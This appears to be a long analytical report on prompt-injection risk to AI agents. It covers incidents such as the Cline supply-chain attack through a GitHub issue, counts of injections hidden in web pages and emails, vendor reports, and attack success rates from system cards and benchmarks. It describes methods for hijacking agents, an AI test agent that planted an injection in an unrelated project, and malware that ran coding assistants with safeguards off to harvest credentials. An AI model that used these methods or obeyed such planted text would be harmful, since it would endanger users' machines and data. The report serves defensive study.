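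The usual figure for the damage is 4,000 installations. It comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a post for the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring had flagged the release after 14 minutes. Likhith reported about 4,000 downloads, which became 4,000 compromised machines in the headline of an article that LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) passed on. Downloads can outnumber machines because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly. One report in the AI Incident Database gives the tool about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so the downloads of the bad version were probably just the tool's normal traffic. Microsoft's security team did see a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed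 OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of people affected was therefore somewhere below 4,000, and nobody has published a better estimate.

Opinions also differ on how bad it was for them. Cline calls the release benign, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and reports that nobody's data was taken. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold with broad access to the machine, and says it remains after the user removes Cline. One LWN reader objected that OpenClaw does nothing until someone connects it to a model, which the release apparently didn't do. Cline's description fits what happened, but the mild outcome depended on the restraint of the attacker, who could have used the same token to release a program that stole passwords.

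The editor extension was not compromised, though it may have come close. If the attacker took every credential the nightly job held, they could have published an update to the extension's users at any time until Cline replaced those credentials on 9 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that many of those users install updates automatically, and that an extension can read their source code and passwords. Snyk is a security partner of Cline, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

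Cline has since dropped the triage agent, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and replaced the long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity tied to each release.

### Who the attackers were

The people who hijacked Remoteli.io's bot were mostly pranksters who wanted a screenshot. Contestants attacked Fiu by invitation. Khan and Brandel were researchers who wanted findings to publish, and Brandel also had a service to sell.

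The Cline attacker's identity and motive are less clear. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. The day before the attack on Cline, someone had used the same account to try a different trick on a test project that New Relic, a software company, had set up for such hunters. LWN's readers suggested that the attack was a joke, a stunt to inflate OpenClaw's numbers, or a demonstration by someone with a security product to sell. Khan presumes that the same person stole the token and used it, but this isn't certain.

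The bounty-hunter explanation fits the harmless payload, but it fits the release less well, because hunters normally report what they find to the company, and this person put unwanted software on strangers' computers. Cline had to treat the release as a break-in whatever the motive, and its users could not have known the motive when they installed it.

None of the four cases involves a criminal known to have made money, but criminals have exploited developers' AI tools in other attacks. In August 2025, according to Snyk, attackers tampered with Nx, a popular set of packages. Their code started the AI coding assistants already installed on developers' machines, with the safety prompts switched off, and used them to search for credentials. The attackers were already running code on the machine, so this wasn't an injection into an agent reading strangers' messages. It does show people with plainly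 hostile aims using the same kind of package that the Cline attacker used a few months later.

Whether the owners learn of an attack depends partly on the attacker's motive. Pranksters post their successes, contestants reveal theirs to win the prize, and researchers usually write to the company, but thieves have good reason to keep quiet. A shop is therefore fairly lucky if it learns of a flaw because a customer has posted a screenshot of its agent promising a free kettle.

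### Why obscurity protects little

Even a three-person company can come under attack, though it may reasonably feel that nobody would bother. One reason is that a new product needs attention, and some of that attention comes from attackers. Remoteli.io's bot lasted less than a day. HackMyClaw got most of its attackers during the burst of interest that followed a forum post. The Y Combinator startups weren't famous, but they belonged to a well-known batch that Brandel could simply work through.

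Copying also makes obscure products easier to attack. An attacker can repeat a tweet without understanding GPT-3. The Cline attacker had even more to draw on, because the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, Khan's test issues supplied wording that worked, and Cacheract could automate the cache poisoning. Only the combination was new. Reporting a flaw privately doesn't prevent such attacks if the researcher's experiments are visible or other people are looking for the same mistake. Bargury found three accounts using different techniques against the New Relic project, all apparently hunting for the same class of flaw.

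Attackers can find targets by searching, too. Cline's code is public, including the file that set up the triage agent, so anyone who searched for that kind of file could see that strangers could trigger the agent and that it could run commands. The attacker moved from New Relic to Cline within a day and so seems to have been going through a list, although this doesn't prove that software made the list.

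In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a software project that no human had chosen as a target. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with internet access and with their developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, recounts how one of them, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, searched GitHub for keywords related to its task and found an unrelated project only because it contained those words. The agent apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise. Among other attacks, it hid an injection in an issue, disguised as a bug report and addressed to any triage agent that might read it. The institute reported that the attacks failed and, as far as it knew, did no real harm.

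A product can also be worth attacking as a way to reach its users. The only secret Cline's triage agent could reach directly was the key that let it use Claude, and on GitHub it could only read the code and write to issues. It was a valuable target mainly because it offered a path to the computers of everyone who installed Cline. The third Y Combinator startup would have similarly exposed its customers' users through every database its agent created. The shop's agent has a smaller version of this problem, since a thief who wants home addresses may target it even if the shop sells few kettles.

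Obscurity still offers some protection. An email address known to 50 customers will receive fewer idle experiments than one on the front page of Hacker News, and none of the products attacked in these four cases was hard to find. The bot replied to strangers in public, Brandel chose only agents that anyone could reach, Irarrázaval invited attacks, and Cline published its code. The cases therefore provide little evidence about agents that only a company's own staff can use. The owners of a public agent don't control when it becomes widely known. One popular post can bring new visitors overnight, while the agent still has the same permissions as the day before.

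### What the four cases leave out

A builder can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from these cases. HackMyClaw's owner invited the attempts it counts. In a similar contest, described in TCM Security's *What Happened When We Invited Hackers to Break our AI Chatbot*, people submitted 195,411 prompts to a chatbot guarding a secret code, and some got it within a few tries. An ordinary support inbox doesn't offer a prize, so neither total predicts how many attacks the shop will face.

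Casco had a commercial reason to publish a dramatic result. It might well have published nothing if Brandel had failed to break into any of the 16 agents, and other firms may have run such tests without reporting them. Brandel also chose which three break-ins to describe, and probably favored the more striking ones.

The Remoteli.io and Cline cases are well documented partly because they happened in public. Anyone could read the bot's tweets, and Bargury could recover the deleted issue because an archive had copied it. An injection sent to the shop by email would leave traces only in a private inbox and the shop's own logs. A founder who has noticed no problems in two years has nothing to write up, even if the agent has been leaking customer records.

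## How common injected instructions are on the web

The Remoteli.io, Y Combinator, HackMyClaw and Cline cases show what attackers can do to a small product, but nobody knows how many similar products attackers have not targeted. Injections on the public web are easier to count, because anyone can download a large sample of pages and search for instructions aimed at AI systems. An injection on a web page becomes an attempt only once an agent reads it, so a builder with such a count still has to estimate how often the agent will encounter one.

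### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They gathered known injections from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to catch variants. The resulting 3,963 phrases matched 27,860 passages. More than half were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles that quoted an injection to explain it. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and judged whether each text was addressed to a machine. They counted matches in HTTP headers,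 the technical information a server sends before the page, without this review because such phrases have no ordinary reason to appear there.

This left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues then queried Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, which can find servers that no web page links to. That brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger total is useful for studying what injections look like, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because they retrieved only pages that matched their searches. The host count also overstates how many people were involved, since half of the hosts carried the same template, which probably means one operator or one piece of software.

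### Who placed the injections, and why

Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the crawl on their own sites. Third parties who publish through a platform, such as employers posting vacancies, had placed another 18%. Visitors had written less than 2%, in comments and posts, but these appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, more than a quarter.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the larger set by apparent aim. An injection could have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

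| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot give itself away | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

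Many of these instructions come from a dispute between people who publish on the web and companies that collect their writing to train models. One site told AI systems to return random numbers and said that anyone who trained a model on its content gave up their intellectual property by doing so. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but this text does both. Bot traps are also mostly defensive. For example, an employer may hide an instruction in a job advert that makes an AI-written application include a telltale phrase.

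Only a small minority of the injections were plainly hostile. Just 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Of the 13 that were meant to steal data, nine targeted the system's hidden instructions and four targeted secrets such as passwords or keys.

54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% contained an explicit instruction to drop the current task. Khodayari and colleagues infer that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these patterns. That is probably true of the injections they found, but they had searched for phrases of this kind, so some of the uniformity comes from their method. Their search would have missed an injection worded as an ordinary business request.

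### How the injections were hidden

About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the page's code and descriptions meant for search engines. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 of the injections were visible to a human reader. Another 2,703 were still there but hidden, typically because the text matched the background colour, was too small to see or was covered by something else. Most of the rest had disappeared since October.

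Injections tend to stay up for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an Internet Archive copy from a year before the crawl, 66% already contained the injection in that copy.

Where an injection is hidden affects which agents are exposed to it. More than half of the injections were in headers. A harness that passes only a page's text to the model discards these, but it also discards the styling that would show a sentence was invisible, so any hidden sentence that gets through looks like part of the article.

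### What happened when models read them

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarise the page containing each injection and supplied the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Compliance was highest, at 8%, when models with up to eight billion parameters read plain text. Larger models followed between 2% and 3.5% of the injections in that format. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for HTML and 0.2% for the raw response with its headers. Khodayari and colleagues think the extra formatting helps a model see that the instruction was hidden. Errors also explain part of the drop. Models produced an error in 20% of HTML trials and 26% of raw response trials, usually because the page was too long for the model's context.

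In six trials, the model flagged the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

These rates apply to injections that people had already put on the web, many of them jokes, and to models that could only write a summary. Attackers who revise their text against a particular agent succeed much more often, and a summary can't show whether the model would have misused a tool if it had one.

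### Google's study and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. Its threat intelligence team also began by searching for typical phrases, then used Gemini to assess the intent of each match and whether the text fitted the page around it. People reviewed the results. The Gemini step can catch distinctions that a phrase list misses, although, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, a model used as a detector can itself be manipulated by an injection.

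Google found a similar mix. Some instructions were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone, and some came from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never stops sending text. Google counted only data theft and destruction as malicious, and found few examples of either. The example it showed of attempted theft was a site owner's experiment. Researchers had published more advanced ways to steal data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

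Google repeated the search on several releases of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could be from 2,500 pages to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, which would hardly be worth reporting. Google expects attacks to grow in number and quality because agents can now do more for an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper. Those reasons are sound, but one three-month comparison without counts adds little support for the prediction.

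The agreement between the two studies supports their findings on the mix of aims. But both began with a phrase search of the same archive, so they could have missed the same injected instructions.

### What security companies found

Security companies look for attacks in data from their own products and investigations. This data can include attacks that a public archive lacks, but the companies also sell protection against what they find.

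Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described thirteen cases in *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The most serious was a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The page's author clearly wanted money and had put in some work, even labelling the hiding methods in the code. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a real ad checker.

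Unit 42 reports the aims of injected instructions only as percentages, led by irrelevant output (28.6%) and data destruction (14.2%). Without totals, these can't be turned into a rate. Unit 42 also grades severity by the writer's intent, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database is "critical" even if no agent would obey it. The article opens with a benign injected instruction, which asks AI agents not to follow the commands the article quotes.

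Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in the same week as Google's study. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, found them by searching live websites for a few typical phrases. Several sites share the same wording, which Sewani takes as a sign of organised tooling, but copying explains it just as well, given how many people repost these phrases as jokes. Sewani also thinks one page's comment label, "AI funnies", was meant to fool anyone checking the code, but it may have been accurate. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the two reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

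Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, so adding up the companies' cases would count some sites twice.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, comes closest to describing an organised campaign. One site posed as the documentation for a software library that doesn't exist, with keywords chosen so that coding agents searching for help would find it. In hidden text, the site's creator told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The same person had ten code repositories leading to similar sites, one of which was already on Unit 42's list. Zscaler gave agents running on 26 models the fake documentation and no spending limit, and four of them paid. It is unclear whether anyone has lost money this way. According to SC Media, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet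 had received payments, but not for the amount requested on the site.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reported the steepest rise, with detections of long malicious prompts in May at about five times their March level and approaching 1% of all prompts Check Point observed. Check Point treats this as a sign of more indirect injection, because attacks hidden in documents or web pages tend to be long, but long jailbreaks pasted in by users would also raise the figure. The published summary gives no sample size, and the makeup of such data matters a great deal. Rojas-Carulla's earlier analysis of attacks in late 2025, *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026*, drew partly on a hacking game in which people attack agents for fun.

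All four companies sell protection against this threat, so they have a reason not to describe it as mostly jokes. This makes their percentages and trends less trustworthy. Their individual examples are still good evidence, because Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler list the web addresses and others can check them.

### What criminals are selling

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported in July 2026 that people on closed criminal forums were selling software that generates injections for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at around $150 a month. The calendar version is the most worrying, because some calendars add an invitation before its recipient accepts it, and an AI assistant may then read an instruction hidden in it while summarising the day's meetings.

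An advertisement shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but the product may not work. Proofpoint, which sells email security, doubted that an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs, and had not yet seen hidden-text injections used regularly or on a large scale. It suspects criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) likewise put the number of confirmed victims at only a handful in May.

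### How often an agent would meet one

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months on average.

Most of these encounters would do little harm. If the agent passed plain text to its model and followed 3.9% of injections, as in the trials, it would follow one about every nine years, and the most likely result would be a page of nonsense. Only ten pages in the larger set had injections that try to steal data. Even if all ten had come from the crawl, the agent would take more than 300 years to encounter one.

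Real agents don't read pages at random, so none of them has this exposure. The affected pages are clustered, averaging 34 per affected host, so an agent might go years without encountering an injection and then encounter dozens in an afternoon on one site. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, but even there, job listings and shopping sites had relatively high rates, which matters for an agent that screens applicants or compares prices.

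Attackers also choose their targets. The fake documentation that Zscaler found was one site among billions of pages, but a coding agent could reach it with a single search for the right error message. The shop's agent is even easier to reach because it opens the links that customers send. A customer who wants a free kettle can plant an injection on a page and email the link at any time, so the owners can't use the rate for random pages to estimate their risk. At that rate, 20 links a day would include one injection about every 17 years.

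The count of one in 124,000 is also too low, by an unknown amount. Khodayari and colleagues call it a lower bound because the phrases they searched for would miss most injections that are disguised, written in another language or placed in an image. The email about a company reorganisation that outside researchers showed OpenAI in 2025 would probably have matched none of them. A hostile site can also show the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and give the crawler a clean page. Common Crawl also excludes private email, pages behind logins and most social media, the places where strangers can most easily write to a particular person's agent.

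The figure is too high for an agent that never reads headers, because at least 45% of the injections in the crawl were in headers.

### What a builder can infer

The most useful thing to know about an agent that reads the web is who picks its pages. If its owners give it a fixed list of established sites, the counts suggest that it will mostly meet pranks, notices against scraping and the occasional advertisement, and that a few of these will spoil its output. For example, if a shop uses an agent to compare kettle prices every night, a rival's page could include an instruction to recommend the rival's kettle, and the shop's owners might never notice. An agent that follows search results or links from strangers may read pages that an attacker has put in its way, so the average for the whole web is almost no use to its builder.

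No comparable count exists for email. Firms that filter email do see injections, but most of those injections don't target agents like the shop's. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, written for the email-security company Sublime Security, Scholten and Filar (2026) said that nearly all the injections they had been seeing tried to make AI security tools pass a malicious message as safe. A researcher told IT Brew of finding "a few dozen" unique emails in one week with hidden text meant to sway an AI filter, but had not seen the trick work. Even these numbers are hard to compare because, according to Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, security firms now use "prompt injection" for almost any use of hidden characters, including old tricks for getting past spam filters.

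In another post, Sublime Security described injection against agents that manage a mailbox as mostly proof of concept so far, and expected it to stay rare until such agents are common. The shop's agent is therefore probably not yet the target of any mass campaign, but it may well receive and read phishing emails with instructions meant for someone else's filter. The owners have most reason to worry about injections written for their shop, perhaps by a customer who has worked out that a machine approves the refunds. They can't estimate the number of these from a web crawl or a security company's average, so they will have to count the ones in their own inbox.

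## How often attacks succeed against current agents

Counting the injections in the shop's inbox would tell the owners how many attempts they face, but not what share of them the agent would follow. For that, they can look at the test results in system cards, the long reports developers publish with new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time in one test, 0.56% in another and 3.7% in a third. Counted by scenario, attacks in the second test succeeded in 13 out of 40. These results are all for the same model, so none of them is much use to the owners until they know how the test worked.

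### What an attack success rate counts

A tester usually builds a set of scenarios, each with a job for the agent, tools for doing it, and a harmful action that the attacker wants. In the coding test behind the 0.56%, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts worked, and they fell in 13 of the scenarios. The 0.56% shows how likely a single injection is to work, but an attacker who kept trying succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Both figures are accurate, so how safe the model looks depends on which one someone quotes.

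The success rate also depends on what the tester counts as a success. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Under AgentDojo's own rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's whole goal, attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded in 34% of the banking cases. The rate was 48% when Jia and colleagues also counted cases where the agent only partly obeyed, such as by sending money to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line. The stricter rule understates the danger, since the attacker would still get the money in such a case.

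Some success rates count only the injections that the agent encountered. For its Claude for Chrome browser extension, Anthropic calculated success as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered. That is the right figure for judging a model's resistance, but to forecast how many attacks will succeed, a builder would have to multiply it by the number of injections the agent is likely to read.

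Whether an attack succeeds also depends on chance, because the same model can respond differently to the same text. Jia and colleagues replayed each case up to the point where the agent read the injection, then let the agent finish several times. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched off, the outcome was almost entirely determined by that point. In banking cases where the agent had originally obeyed the injection, it obeyed again 97% of the time on average, compared with 6% in cases where it hadn't. With reasoning switched on, the share of cases that could go either way rose from 7% to 28% across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. For some reasoning agents, a rerun contradicted the original result up to 35% of the time.

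Benchmarks typically run each case once, but Jia and colleagues think agents that reason need more runs. On three of the four groups of tasks, it took 3 to 11 runs per case to label Qwen3-8B's usual behaviour with 90% reliability. If the shop's owners send their agent one hostile email and it refuses to follow the instructions, they haven't learned much about how it will handle the same email tomorrow.

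### How the rate varies with the model and the job

The July system card includes tests of agents writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded with the model's reasoning on and no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Operating a screen | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
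| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Only comparisons within a column make sense. In coding and screen work, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts per scenario, while in browsing, professional human testers made ten.

The ranking of the models changes from column to column. Mythos 5 resisted nearly every attack in the coding test but did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser. Sonnet 5 did best in coding and browsing but was third of four at operating a screen. A builder who chose a model for a browser agent based on its coding score could therefore end up with one that resists browser attacks poorly.

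Reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents from injections. Opus 4.8 followed 17.44% of the injections in the coding test without reasoning and 7.03% with it, but in the browser, reasoning raised its rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. Jia and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3 but raised it against Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Even the order in which the harness assembles the text can affect how often attacks succeed. Jia and colleagues moved the list of available tools from the operator's instructions to a position after the newest tool result, so that the injection was no longer near the end of the context. The success rate in the banking cases fell from 48% to 29%. They were studying how to monitor agents and don't offer this as a defence, but the result means that two services with the same model and customers could have quite different rates.

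### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test an agent is to run a collection of known attacks against it. Others can easily repeat the test, and every model faces the same attacks. But the model's developer may have already seen those attacks.

Wang and colleagues compared published attacks on agents with the attacks used to test defences. Of the 37 attack papers they collected, 14 used automated search to find wording that works, but tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates. Wang and colleagues call the result a "false sense of security", because a defence can look robust against the templates without having been tested against automated search.

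Public contests partly solve this problem by bringing in people who revise their attacks. In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which opened in December 2024, contestants emailed a simulated assistant that had various defences and tried to make it send a message on their behalf. A hostile customer writing to the shop is in a similar position. In 2025 Gray Swan ran a public competition against agents from several developers, and its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark uses attacks from that competition as a fixed test.

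By the summer of 2026, Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on the ART benchmark for several releases in a row, so Anthropic stopped reporting it. A nearly perfect score shows that a model resists the attacks contestants thought of in 2025. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they got past existing defences by tailoring stronger attacks to them. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that a model may perform well against established attack patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones.

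The results of an adaptive test can also go out of date. In February 2026, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, even without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In July, Anthropic's coding attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model, in 23 of 40 scenarios. Either the newer model was weaker or the attack had improved, but the rates alone don't show which.

"Adaptive" tests also vary in difficulty. Gray Swan's tool refined its coding attacks against earlier models before trying them on Opus 5. An attacker who refined attacks against Opus 5 itself might achieve a success rate above 0.56%. If the earlier models included Opus 4.8, the test also exaggerates how much Opus 5 improved on it. But in the screen test, where the tool optimised its attacks directly against the test cases, the gap between the two models was about as wide. This suggests that most of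 the improvement is real.

In other ways these tests are harder on the agent than real attacks. The test attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets up to 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how a service is built and risks detection with every failure. Anthropic had also previously reported on a live bounty programme, in which outsiders attacked its latest model for rewards, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

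### Comparing models from different developers

Most published rates can't be compared across companies. VentureBeat listed the injection tests that four developers had disclosed by the spring of 2026. Anthropic used ART, its own set of 129 browser environments and Gray Swan's automated attacker. OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connectors, the links between its model and outside services. Google published a model card and a separate safety report, and Meta had no card for a closed model. The difference between a 1% rate from one of these companies and a 5% rate from another may be due more to the tests than to the models.

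The best common test comes from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who drew on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection and whose co-authors worked at OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to make agents take irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

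Anthropic ran this benchmark on its own models and those of several competitors. The figures below are the probability that an attacker finds a working attack within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
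| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it tested Claude without added safeguards, while the other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had some. It also marked the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable, because contestants had attacked that model when the benchmark's attacks were being collected, and attacks chosen partly because they beat a model will make it look weak.

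The benchmark tests these models against a fixed list of 1,130 attacks that people had already written, so a 2% result doesn't predict how well a contestant would do if they spent an afternoon attacking only Opus 5.

The differences between models matter to a small business because it is tempting to pick the cheapest model that can answer emails. On this test, an attacker was about 22 times as likely to succeed against Luna as against Opus 5. Luna and Sol also differ widely, although both belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The shop's owners should look up the result for the exact model they plan to use, since a family's reputation may be based on its strongest model.

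Developers have released newer models since July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant overall. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

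### What repeated attempts add up to

A low rate per attempt can still give an attacker good odds over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the shop's agent follows one injection in a thousand. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is above 99%. A single attacker can send 500 hostile emails in a day, though the shop may never receive that many.

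Real test results differ from this formula's predictions because attempts are rarely independent. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. On the newer benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20%.

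This happens because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Opus 5's result in the screen test is an extreme example. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%). All the successes came in one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If every scenario had carried the same risk, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14.

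The shop is a single scenario, and its owners don't know in advance whether it resembles the thirteen where the attacks failed or the one where some succeeded. The published 0.54% success rate doesn't describe the shop's risk in either case. Another 200 hostile emails will probably achieve nothing if the shop resembles the thirteen, but an attacker will need only about 13 emails on average if it resembles the one.

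The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because it gives every attempt the same chance of working. An attacker who learns from each failure should improve, and can improve faster when the agent's replies reveal more about why it refused.

### No success in 720 attempts

The best result for any current agent comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, Trajectory Labs tested different models in the versions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that were public on 17 July 2026. It used 72 indirect injection scenarios that it had withheld from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, which adds checks around the model.

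Keeping the scenarios secret strengthened the test, because Anthropic couldn't have trained the models or adjusted the checks to pass it. The result also fits the browser test in the July system card, where auto mode reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. Headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* are based on that zero, which the model and its safeguards achieved together. A builder who runs Opus 5 in a home-made harness doesn't get auto mode.

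The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in this test. An agent that followed one injection in a thousand would get through 720 independent attempts without a failure about 49% of the time, so the test could easily miss the 0.1% rate that gave an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts.

When no attack succeeds, statisticians calculate how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If the rate were about 0.4%, all 720 attempts would fail 5% of the time. Any higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.4% is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

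This calculation again assumes that the attempts are independent. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. The ten runs of a scenario share a task and surroundings, so if the agent resists the first, it will probably resist most of the others. If only the scenarios count as independent, the sample shrinks to 72 and the upper bound rises to about 4%. A fair upper bound is somewhere between that and the original figure, since Jia and colleagues' reruns show that repeating a case gives some new information about an agent that reasons.

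The screen test shows how badly the smaller bound can mislead. Suppose Gray Swan had left out the one scenario in which Opus 5 failed, where attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The test would then have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts. Treating those attempts as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.12%, far below the omitted scenario's rate. Treating the 13 remaining scenarios as the sample would give an upper bound of about 21%, which is loose but high enough to include that scenario's rate.

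The 0.4% and 4% figures describe what to expect from more scenarios like the 72 that Trajectory Labs used, not from a new adaptive attack. An attacker with a new idea searches until they find something those scenarios left out, rather than picking at random from similar ones. Running each of the 72 scenarios a thousand times would reduce the statistical uncertainty about them but reveal nothing about a method that none of them used.

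Weeks after Trajectory Labs ran its test, Johann Rehberger successfully attacked auto mode, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Willison later decided that Rehberger's technique was a confused environment attack rather than an injection. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how the agent handled a defined set of attacks, and Rehberger tried a different one.

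### How much weight trained resistance can bear

The strongest models have probably made success unlikely for unsophisticated attackers, such as someone who copies a hostile sentence from a forum and emails it to a shop. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this than by its other scores. In the July coding, screen and browser tests, with reasoning on and no added safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about an eighth to a thirteenth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, whose own system card dates from late May. The gain was smaller on the benchmark shared with other developers, where an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Earlier, about 2,000 people tried and failed to get a secret out of an assistant running on Opus 4.6.

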